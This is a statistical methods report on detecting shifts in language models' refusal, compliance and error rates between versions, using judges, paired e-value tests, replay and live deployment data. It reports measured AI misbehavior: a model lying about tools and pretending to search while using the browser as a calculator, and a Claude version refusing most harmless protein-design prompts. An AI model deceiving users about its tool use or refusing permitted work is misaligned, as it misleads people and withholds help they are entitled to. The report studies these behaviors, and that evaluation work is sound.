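Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance (limited help with warnings). For Llama 3.1 8B, 83.1% of responses were refusals, 10.9% were partial and 5.9% were compliant. The model's responses to the same request fell into more than one category for 32% of the requests.

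If every request had the same 83.1% chance of refusal, more than 97% of them would have changed category within 20 responses. The observed share is lower, so most of the variation is between prompts. The share that changes also depends on the number of responses. A prompt with a 95% chance of refusal gives mixed results in 23% of sets of five responses and 64% of sets of 20.

The within-prompt correlation is more useful for planning a test, and Larsen's figures give a lower limit for it. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, Llama refused 79.3% of the time, and on average 94.4% of a prompt's responses fell into its most common category. Two responses to a prompt can disagree only if at least one falls outside that category, so at most 2 × 5.6% = 11.2% of pairs disagree about refusal. Responses to two unrelated prompts would disagree 2 × 0.793 × 0.207 = 32.8% of the time, so the correlation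 is at least 1 − 11.2/32.8 = 0.66. Llama's 17,520 responses therefore estimate its refusal rate no more precisely than about 1,300 independent responses would.

Higher temperatures generally make responses less consistent. The table shows the share of requests whose five responses at a single temperature did not all get the same label:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
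|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

If Llama's refusal rate is about the same at every temperature, its within-prompt correlation is at least 0.91 at temperature 0 and at least 0.55 at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, the responses sometimes varied between runs, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. Llama produced identical text all five times for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did for 18%.

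The correlation also depends on the prompts. For 89% of 112 requests for copyrighted material, no category contained 16 or more of the 20 responses. The same was true of 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Evaluators should therefore measure the correlation on their own prompts, at the temperature users will get.

A model sometimes refuses a prompt in one run but not in others. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts. The model refused 98 of them when it always chose the most probable next word. After 50 random samples per prompt, the best estimate was that only 94 prompts had a refusal probability above 95%. Such estimates take many samples. With the paper's prior, ten refusals in ten samples still leave about a 31% chance that the refusal probability is 95% or lower.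 Fifty refusals in fifty samples reduce that chance to about 2%.

### A version compared with itself and with its successor

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also compared models with themselves, as Richter and colleagues did. It used 40 configurations, most of them fine-tuned variants of two small models. Each configuration answered three sets of questions, on self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests, and then answered them again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 3 of 120 comparisons, while about six should do so by chance. Each of the 120 was a single planned comparison, not a sequential test.

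In Kaplan's self-comparisons, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. Running the same model on different rented servers also shifted the results by up to 3 points, which is a good reason to run versions A and B side by side.

Kaplan worded each self-interest question in six ways. In the comparison for one fine-tuned model with no detectable change, the design effect was 0.9, so the correlation between wordings did not inflate the variance. For the model that changed most, the design effect was 3.0 because the size of the change varied between questions.

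Real updates also produce opposing changes that nearly cancel, as in the earlier invented examples. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two pairs of successive models and sampled ten answers per question. The within-question correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B, but by Cacioli's criterion, results improved on 306 questions and worsened on 254. Half of these questions changed by at least nine answers out of ten. If each of the 560 questions counts as one discordant pair, McNemar's e-process gives 0.59, which is no evidence of an overall difference.

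Cacioli's criterion is too lenient for borderline questions, though. It applies one margin of error to every question, and that margin is small because the answers to most questions are always right or always wrong. A change of two answers out of ten therefore counts as reliable. A question with a 50% chance of a right answer would change by at least that much about half the time even if the evaluator compared a version with itself. The results for the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, are harder to use because Cacioli's figures imply two different totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591.

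### How often judges agree

Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of them. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because both judges label most responses as refusals. If they assigned labels at random, each at its usual rates, they would still agree 71.2% of the time. Cohen's κ measures how much of the remaining gap the judges close:

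κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The Llama judge labeled more of the responses as refusals (87.0%) than the Claude judge did (80.4%). An evaluator who used one judge for version A and the other for version B would see a difference of 6.6 percentage points between identical sets of responses. With one response per prompt, McNemar's e-process would typically reach 20 after about 150 prompts in this comparison.

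The model's apparent stability also depends on the judge. With the Llama judge, 32% of requests changed category, compared with 27.3% with the Claude judge. In a separate check on the two models that both judges had labeled, the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. Borderline responses are both more variable and harder to label, so this drop doesn't show that the judges caused the rest of the changes.

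*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement using the labels refusal, compliance and unusable, which nearly match the three categories here. Two language models reached a κ of 0.88 on 7,200 responses in six languages. Native speakers checked one model's labels in each of the five Indian languages, and κ was at least 0.85 in four of them but 0.56 in Telugu. The figures from this check may be too high, since the speakers could see the model's labels.

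In Telugu, four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. If judging errors depend on the prompt, collecting more responses to the same prompt doesn't average out the errors.

### Judging errors that are the same for both versions

Suppose the judge labels 90% of true refusals as refusals (its sensitivity) and 95% of other responses as something else (its specificity). If the true refusal rate is p, the judged rate is

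0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.85p + 0.05.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the multiplier is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If the same error rates apply to both versions, equal true rates produce equal judged rates, so the null hypothesis still holds for the judged rates. True rates of 30% and 40% become judged rates of 30.5% and 39%, which shrinks the difference from 10 points to 8.5. If the two versions are tested on separate prompts, detecting the smaller difference takes about 38% more responses.

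The same errors weaken a paired test far more, because they turn matching responses into discordant pairs. In the earlier table of 1,000 prompts, only A refuses on 20 and only B refuses on 50. If the judge makes independent errors on each response at these rates, the expected counts become about 73 and 98. McNemar's e-value falls from 103 to about 0.6, and a bettor who knew the rates would typically need about 1,570 prompts instead of 450. Errors that depend only on the prompt weaken the test less, because they tend to affect both versions' responses in the same way.

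With three categories, if the judge mislabels responses at the same rates for both versions, the null hypothesis that each category has the same probability in both versions is still preserved, but the mislabeling can create a false change in one category. Suppose the judge labels 20% of errors and 5% of compliant responses as refusals. If an update turns a tenth of all responses from compliance into errors, the judged refusal rate rises by 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 percentage points, although the true rate stays the same.

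### Judging errors that differ between versions

A new version may refuse in a way that the judge detects less often, for example by politely changing the subject. Suppose both versions truly refuse 30% of prompts, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. The judge then correctly labels 28.5% of A's responses and 27% of B's as refusals. False refusals add the same amount to both, so the measured refusal rates differ by 1.5 points.

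A long enough test will detect this gap. If both versions refuse exactly the same prompts, the specificity is 0.95 and the judging errors are independent, a bettor who knew the judged rates would need about 2,900 prompts to detect it in a paired test. The error guarantee applies to the hypothesis that the judged rates are equal. That hypothesis is false here, so more data makes the test more likely to conclude wrongly that the versions refuse at different rates.

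Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, but they cancel only if they are the same for both versions' responses. Comparing a model with itself can't test that condition, because both samples have the same style.

Judges can be much worse at labeling one model's responses than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two models. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, hardly better than guessing. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. Two successive versions of one model should be more alike than Qwen and Gemma, but an evaluator can't assume that. Larsen's judge was also less consistent for one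 model than another, giving different labels to 0.4% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses.

The judge can also change between the two evaluations. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five updates to judge models changed how severely the models graded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested three judges and found more disagreement between the old and new versions than between two runs of the same version. An evaluator who has stored A's responses should therefore have the current judge label them again along with B's.

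For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) keeps a fixed set of human-labeled responses and regularly has the current judge rescore them. A separate e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. In all 60 runs with a real judge update, the method attributed the change to the judge. An ordinary test repeated after every observation gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. But the fixed responses can't show whether an unchanged judge is worse at labeling responses in the new version's style.

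### Correcting the labels

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, an evaluator can test for equality without correcting them. To estimate the true rate, they can reverse the formula:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judged rate of 30.5% then gives 0.255/0.85 = 30%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests. For three categories, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table showing the probability of each judged label given each true label.

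The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from human labels, and should do so separately for each version. In Fiedler's biology example, using one set of error rates for both models increased the false difference to 33 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates do not in general carry over from one AI agent to another.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each version requires many human labels. Suppose humans label 200 responses from each version, half of them refusals. With the error rates above and a true refusal rate of 30%, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, however many responses the judge labels. If humans instead labeled both versions' responses to 200 prompts and the evaluator ignored the judge, the standard error in the 1,000-prompt example would be about 1.9 points. Lee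 and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they tested on human preference data would reduce the variance below that of human labels alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, make better use of the judge in an anytime-valid paired test. They compare right and wrong answers, but refusals would work the same way. Each prompt has an outcome Y, which is 1 if only B refuses, −1 if only A refuses and 0 otherwise. For every prompt, the judge supplies a predicted outcome m, and the average of these predictions over the whole list is μ. The method draws one prompt at a time for human labeling and calculates

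Z = μ + (Y − m)/r,

where r is the prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. The average value of Z equals the true average difference on the list even if the judge is biased, because the human labels correct the predictions. To test whether B's refusal rate exceeds A's by more than a tolerance δ, the evaluator multiplies the running total by 1 + λ(Z − δ) after each draw.

Skipping prompts on which the judge is confident can slow the test. Suppose μ is 0.03, δ is 0.01 and the judge is nearly certain that only B refuses a prompt, so m is 0.99. If a human finds that only A refuses, Y − m is −1.99. With uniform sampling, the stake λ can be about 0.5 without any risk of a negative total. If the evaluator selects this prompt a tenth as often, the correction is ten times larger and λ can be at most about 0.05. Every bet has to stay this small, even if the judge never makes such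 a mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each prompt a minimum chance of selection proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. In simulations and on two question-answering datasets, their method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

The guarantee covers the average outcome on a fixed list of prompts, not the wider population of prompts. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) instead assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed population, and builds confidence sequences that combine several judges' outputs with selected human labels.

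### Partial refusals

A response that gives only half of the requested instructions is neither a refusal nor full compliance, and how evaluators classify such responses can change the result substantially. In Larsen's data, Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of requests and partially answered 6.5%, while Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% and partially answered 14.4%. The gap between their refusal rates is 14 percentage points if partial answers count as compliance, and about 6 if they count as refusals.

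The rule for partial answers also affects how stable the labels look. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed from one of the three labels to another. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. Fewer changes don't necessarily mean better agreement between judges. In the data labeled by both judges, κ rises from 0.62 to 0.72 if partial answers count as compliance, but falls to 0.55 if they count as refusals.

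The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the results, since trying both and reporting the larger difference would inflate the false positive rate. If partial answers are common, making them a fourth category is safer. The paired bet then needs one more stake, which the evaluator can set halfway between those for refusal and compliance, so that a move from refusal to a partial answer counts half as much as a move to full compliance. Learning a fourth category's probability slows the test a little, but the evaluator can still see which categories the responses moved to.

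### Errors, exclusions and retries

Without an error category, the judge has to give broken responses another label. Larsen's labels had no error category, and the compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature. Larsen warns that this low rate may be due to incoherent responses rather than safer behavior.

Many evaluators drop errors or send the prompt again, and the refusal rate then depends on which they choose. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless and always draw compliance, while each harmful prompt has a 50% chance of a refusal and a 50% chance of an error:

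| Treatment of errors | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Keep errors as a category | 25% |
| Exclude errors | 33% |
| Retry until there is an answer | 50% |

Excluding errors removes many of the harmful prompts from the calculation. Retrying keeps them all, but turns every error into a refusal. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The first reflects what happens to a user who gets an error and gives up, and the third reflects what happens to a user whose app retries automatically.

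If errors come from random server faults that affect all responses equally, excluding or retrying them does not bias the refusal rate. But errors often depend on the version. Kaplan allowed a reasoning model up to 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for its reasoning and answer together, and repeated the question if the model ran out before answering. The original model almost never ran out. It ran out at least once on 30% of the questions after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, and on 40% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

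These retries probably hid part of the change in behavior, because they discarded the longest chains of reasoning, which seem to have contained more of it. For a model whose fine-tuning data was three-quarters harmful, aligned answers on self-interest fell by 1.2 points in the runs with retries, which was within the noise. When Kaplan instead cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, they fell by 4.4 points, which was statistically detectable.

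Whether errors can be safely excluded depends on the null hypothesis. Under per-prompt equality, the paired test stays valid if every prompt on which either version produces an error is dropped, because the remaining responses still have the same probabilities for both versions, but the test can't detect a change in the error rate. Under marginal equality, the exclusion can create a false difference, because the two versions may produce errors on different kinds of prompts.

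An evaluator can avoid these problems by recording a failed first attempt as an error and storing any retry separately. To estimate how often a version would refuse if it never failed, the evaluator has to treat errors as missing answers, so the data give only a range. With 30% refusals and 10% errors, that rate lies between 30% and 40%. A comparison between two versions is conclusive only if the result is the same for every combination of rates in their ranges.

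## Evidence from deployed systems

Lindon and Malek describe two cases in which Netflix ran anytime-valid tests on live users. The first compared a signup page offering the usual payment methods with one that added extra methods. The extra methods might bring in new subscribers, or only attract people who would otherwise have paid another way.

The confidence sets soon had no value in common, which showed that the signup rates were not constant. Lindon and Malek then switched to the next-event test, which counts only signups and needs only the ratio between the two rates to be constant. They found no evidence against a constant ratio, and they could identify the better page after about one week instead of the planned nine. One experiment can't show how much time the test usually saves, since a nine-week plan presumably allows for much smaller differences than the one they found.

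In the second case, Netflix gave a new release of its app to randomly chosen devices and counted successful play starts, which the app logs whenever a title begins to play. A bug stopped some streams from starting. In less than a second, the confidence sequence for the ratio of play starts (new release to old) fell below 1. Engineers cancelled the release, which would have affected about 60% of all devices.

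That speed is less surprising given how few events the test needs. If the two groups are equally large and affected devices log nothing, the new release produces 40% as many play starts as the old one. With a uniform prior, the test then needs only about 50 play starts in total, which a large streaming service records almost at once. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), such tests also let Netflix stop a bad release automatically, so developers don't have to watch it.

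### What carries over to language models

Language model errors are the closest match to the play-start case, because the server can log time-outs and empty outputs without a judge. If the two versions get equal traffic, and version A fails on 2% of prompts and version B on 60%, nearly every error comes from B. With a uniform prior, the e-value exceeds 20 if the first eight errors all come from B.

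Refusals are harder to compare because a judge has to identify them, and its mistakes may differ between versions. The changes of interest are also often small. If A refuses 10% of prompts and B refuses 11%, a bettor who knew these rates would typically need about 2,600 refusals, from about 25,000 responses, to reach an e-value of 20.

The Netflix events are also closer to independent than chat refusals are. A visitor normally signs up only once, and hardly any device starts two titles in the same second, whereas a single chat user can produce dozens of refusals in an evening.

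### OpenAI's simulated deployments

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating before release how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They keep each conversation up to that message and have the candidate model write the next response. An automatic judge checks the response for 20 kinds of undesired behavior. After the release, the same judge checks the new model's real responses to measure how accurate the forecast was.

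The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason before they answer. Of the 20 behaviors, the closest to the outcomes in this report are the 11 kinds of unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, many of which amount to compliance where the model should have refused. Refusals and errors are not among the 20.

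These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so if the true rate is 10, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, in the last row of the table, was too low by a factor of 21.

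Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For unsafe content alone, they were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

However, the results did not support Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis, which was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's behavior better than assuming it would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score gives the most weight to large errors on common behaviors. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools nearly offsets its large loss on fabricated facts, and the calculator behavior accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The forecasts came from a pipeline that the researchers improved after the release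 but before they looked at the outcomes.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay GPT-5.4's own traffic. The model and the kind of conversation were the same on both sides, so the rates should have matched. For some behaviors they were far apart, probably because the replay used different software from the live service. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator who compares B's replayed responses with A's original live ones can therefore find a difference even if A and B are identical. Replaying both versions through the same software avoids this.

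OpenAI states that the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only one response, so it doesn't capture how users react to the new model. The sample leaves out business customers, API users, and conversations with attached files.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models each write a new final response, and compared the results with the rates in each model's real traffic.

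Estimates from the public conversations were rough but useful, and about 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the models, report an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behavior, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

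The estimates were worst for six behaviors that depend on tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll write that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report for a group of eight behaviors that includes all six. Larger errors for these six behaviors are plausible, but the factor of 37 is not reliable.

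### Which comparisons reuse conversations

The OpenAI studies mix several kinds of comparison, and a paired test suits only some of them:

| Purpose | What the researchers compared | Same conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the forecast | GPT-5.4 on old GPT-5.2 conversations, and GPT-5.4 in new live traffic | No |
| Check the realism of the replay | GPT-5.4 replaying its own traffic, and its original responses | Same traffic |
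| Measure the effect of changing traffic | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2 conversations, and on GPT-5.4 conversations | No |
| Compare models on WildChat | Five models on one set of public conversations | Yes |

Sheahan and Carroll compared each model's overall rates in the WildChat replay, which discards the information about which conversations changed. The replay could have produced a paired table for every two models, which would have kept that information.

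None of the tests in these studies is sequential. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the measurement period in advance as days 7 to 21 after release and analyzed the data at the end. A sequential test would have been practical at this scale. If OpenAI had split live traffic evenly between two models with the observed rates of hate, 18 and 39 per 100,000, the next-event test would have needed about 125,000 conversations per model. This assumes a uniform prior and independent conversations.

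### Live users or replayed prompts

Companies also compare models by assigning live users to them at random. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments that each took a new, small sample of users and divided it equally between the current model and a candidate. Programmers accepted fewer suggestions from one early candidate than from the current model. A replay could not have measured this because it has no users to accept suggestions.

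Replaying the same prompts through both versions takes far fewer responses than comparing them on separate prompts from live users. For the earlier table of 1,000 prompts, a bettor who knew the rates would need about 450 shared prompts, compared with about 2,700 pairs of separate prompts. Replay also keeps a faulty version away from the public.

The main weakness of replay is that the conversations come from users of the old version. If A refuses a request, the user may reword it and try again, and the log then contains several attempts that A's refusal caused, even though B might have answered the first one. An evaluator can avoid this by replaying only the first message of each conversation, but then learns nothing about later messages.

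A replay can also miss parts of the live product. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudoscientific statement in all 15 runs through its website. Through the API, the same version gave the statement a score. A replay through the API would have recorded compliance where visitors to the website got refusals.

The two methods work well in sequence. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design for business AI systems in which a change is first tested on stored examples and then applied to perhaps 10% of live traffic, with an automatic return to the old version if results get worse.

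In the live stage, the evaluator should also check that each version receives its intended share of users. The Copilot developers found no mismatch in any of their experiments. A mismatch can be a sign of lost data as well as faulty assignment. If the logging software drops empty responses, for example, the version with more errors will seem to have fewer users and a lower error rate than it really has.

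### When the traffic changes

Live traffic can violate the assumption of fixed probabilities even when the AI model doesn't change. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals in WildChat. One fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of prompts with some sign of risky content in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Once Kireyev accounted for the content of the prompts, the date added almost nothing to predictions of refusal, so the rate probably rose because users were sending different prompts.

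A one-version test would quickly reject the November rate on the March traffic. A bettor who knew the new rate would typically need only about 23 responses. The rejection would be correct, since the rate did change, but it would be a mistake to attribute the change to the model. Similarly, a developer who replaced A with B in the winter and compared the refusal rates before and after could find a threefold increase even if the two models were identical.

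OpenAI's data show the same problem over a shorter timescale. For the median behavior, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and its successor. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation.

Running both versions at the same time with random assignment solves most of the problem of rates that change over time. The two-sample e-value, the next-event test and the stratified test can all test whether the two versions have equal rates, even when those rates change for both versions together.

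The system around the comparison can also change during a test. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), the developers of a design tool upgraded its underlying AI model during a live test. A sequential test of equality can continue through such an upgrade if both groups receive it at the same time. An estimate of the difference between the groups should start again, because the upgrade may have changed that difference.

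### Several messages from one user

Repeated messages from one person break the independence assumption. In Kireyev's data on GPT-4 Turbo, 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from an IP address that appeared more than once. The GPT-3.5 Turbo data had about 30,000 conversations from 10,130 users. Grouping them by user made the standard error of Kireyev's main estimate 6.55 times as large, so the conversations provided only about as much information as 700 independent ones.

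With an average of three conversations per user, equally active users could have raised the variance by at most a factor of three. The actual factor was 43, so a few very active users probably caused most of the increase. Kireyev was estimating how refusals affect users' willingness to continue, and the factor for a refusal rate could be quite different. The result still shows that the average number of messages per user can be a poor guide to how much the variance increases.

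The design-tool developers assigned users rather than messages to the two groups, so nobody switched between versions. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) likewise treats the device as the unit in streaming tests. The statistical test has to use the same unit as the assignment, or it will give too many false positives.

One solution is to use the averaged bet from the paired tests, with users in place of prompts. The evaluator pairs each new user of A with a user of B who arrives at about the same time, follows both for a fixed period, such as a day, then places a single bet on their average stakes. If the versions are the same, random assignment keeps this bet fair. If the B user gets forty refusals and the A user gets only compliance, a stake of 0.4 on refusal multiplies the total by 1.4, while forty separate bets would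 multiply it by about 700,000. The stakes for each pair must depend only on pairs that have already finished, and the final decision has to wait until the follow-up period ends.

The model version can also affect how many messages people send. In Kireyev's estimates, a refusal by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 made users about 17 percentage points less likely to write again. Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo were more persistent, and 78% of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. If B refuses more often, its users may leave early, which removes some later refusals from the data, or try again, which adds more. Neither effect causes false positives when the versions are identical, but both distort the estimated difference. Counting only each user's first message removes this distortion.

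### Outages that hit both versions

If a data center fails for ten minutes and both versions return only errors, the error probability jumps to 100%, which breaks the assumption of fixed rates. Because both versions fail together, their responses over the whole run are also no longer independent of each other.

The effect of an outage that hits both versions depends on the test. A one-version test rejects the hypothesis that the error rate is at its usual level. The joint confidence set can wrongly exclude the true rates because it counts the same outage twice. The two-sample e-value and the paired bet remain valid, and matching errors can't increase either of them.

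An outage also makes it harder to measure a real difference in errors. Suppose B normally makes twice as many errors as A. During the outage both fail every time, so the ratio drops to 1. If most of the logged errors come from those ten minutes, the estimated ratio will be close to 1.

Outages distort the comparison most when the versions run at different times. If an evaluator has stored A's responses and the service fails while B is running, eight consecutive time-outs on prompts that A answered are enough to raise McNemar's e-process for errors above 20. Sending each prompt to both versions at the same time prevents this, provided they share servers. If B runs on its own, less reliable servers, the test will correctly find more errors, but its result won't show whether the model or the hardware caused them.

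Replay has the opposite problem. It may underestimate the error rate that users experience, because the original outages don't happen again. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools that the coding model calls. They gave this model the original session, partly so that it could reproduce temporary service failures.

### Refusal rates across model versions

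In Kireyev's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of the prompts with the highest risk scores, the November 2023 version refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%. This comparison is rough because the three versions served different users in different months, so changes in the prompts may explain part of the differences.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *RefusalBench*. They sent 141 prompts about protein design to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. On the harmless prompts, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 33% of the time and version 4.7 refused 77%. Across all prompts, version 4.7 alone refused in 112 trials and version 4.6 alone refused in one.

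Weidener and colleagues used McNemar's test once, on the finished data, and treated the five trials per prompt as separate observations. They also reported results that count each prompt once, by majority vote. In those results, 23 prompts changed to refusal in version 4.7 and none changed the other way. McNemar's e-process with a uniform prior gives about 350,000 for these counts. With the prompts in random order, the e-process would typically have passed 20 after about 50 prompts.

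This is very strong evidence against per-prompt equality. It is weaker evidence about biology prompts in general, because the researchers built the 141 prompts from a small number of templates. It also does not show that the model itself changed. Nearly all the refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues think may reflect a filter around the model. Users see the same result either way, but a developer looking for the cause would need to test the model and the filter separately.

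This study's labels include a class for unusable responses, so a three-category comparison was possible, but the tests between versions use only refusals. We found no published sequential test of refusals, compliance and errors in a deployed language model, although companies may run such tests privately. The closest match is the auditing test by Richter and colleagues, who tried it on toxicity and translation scores in their own experiments, not on live traffic.
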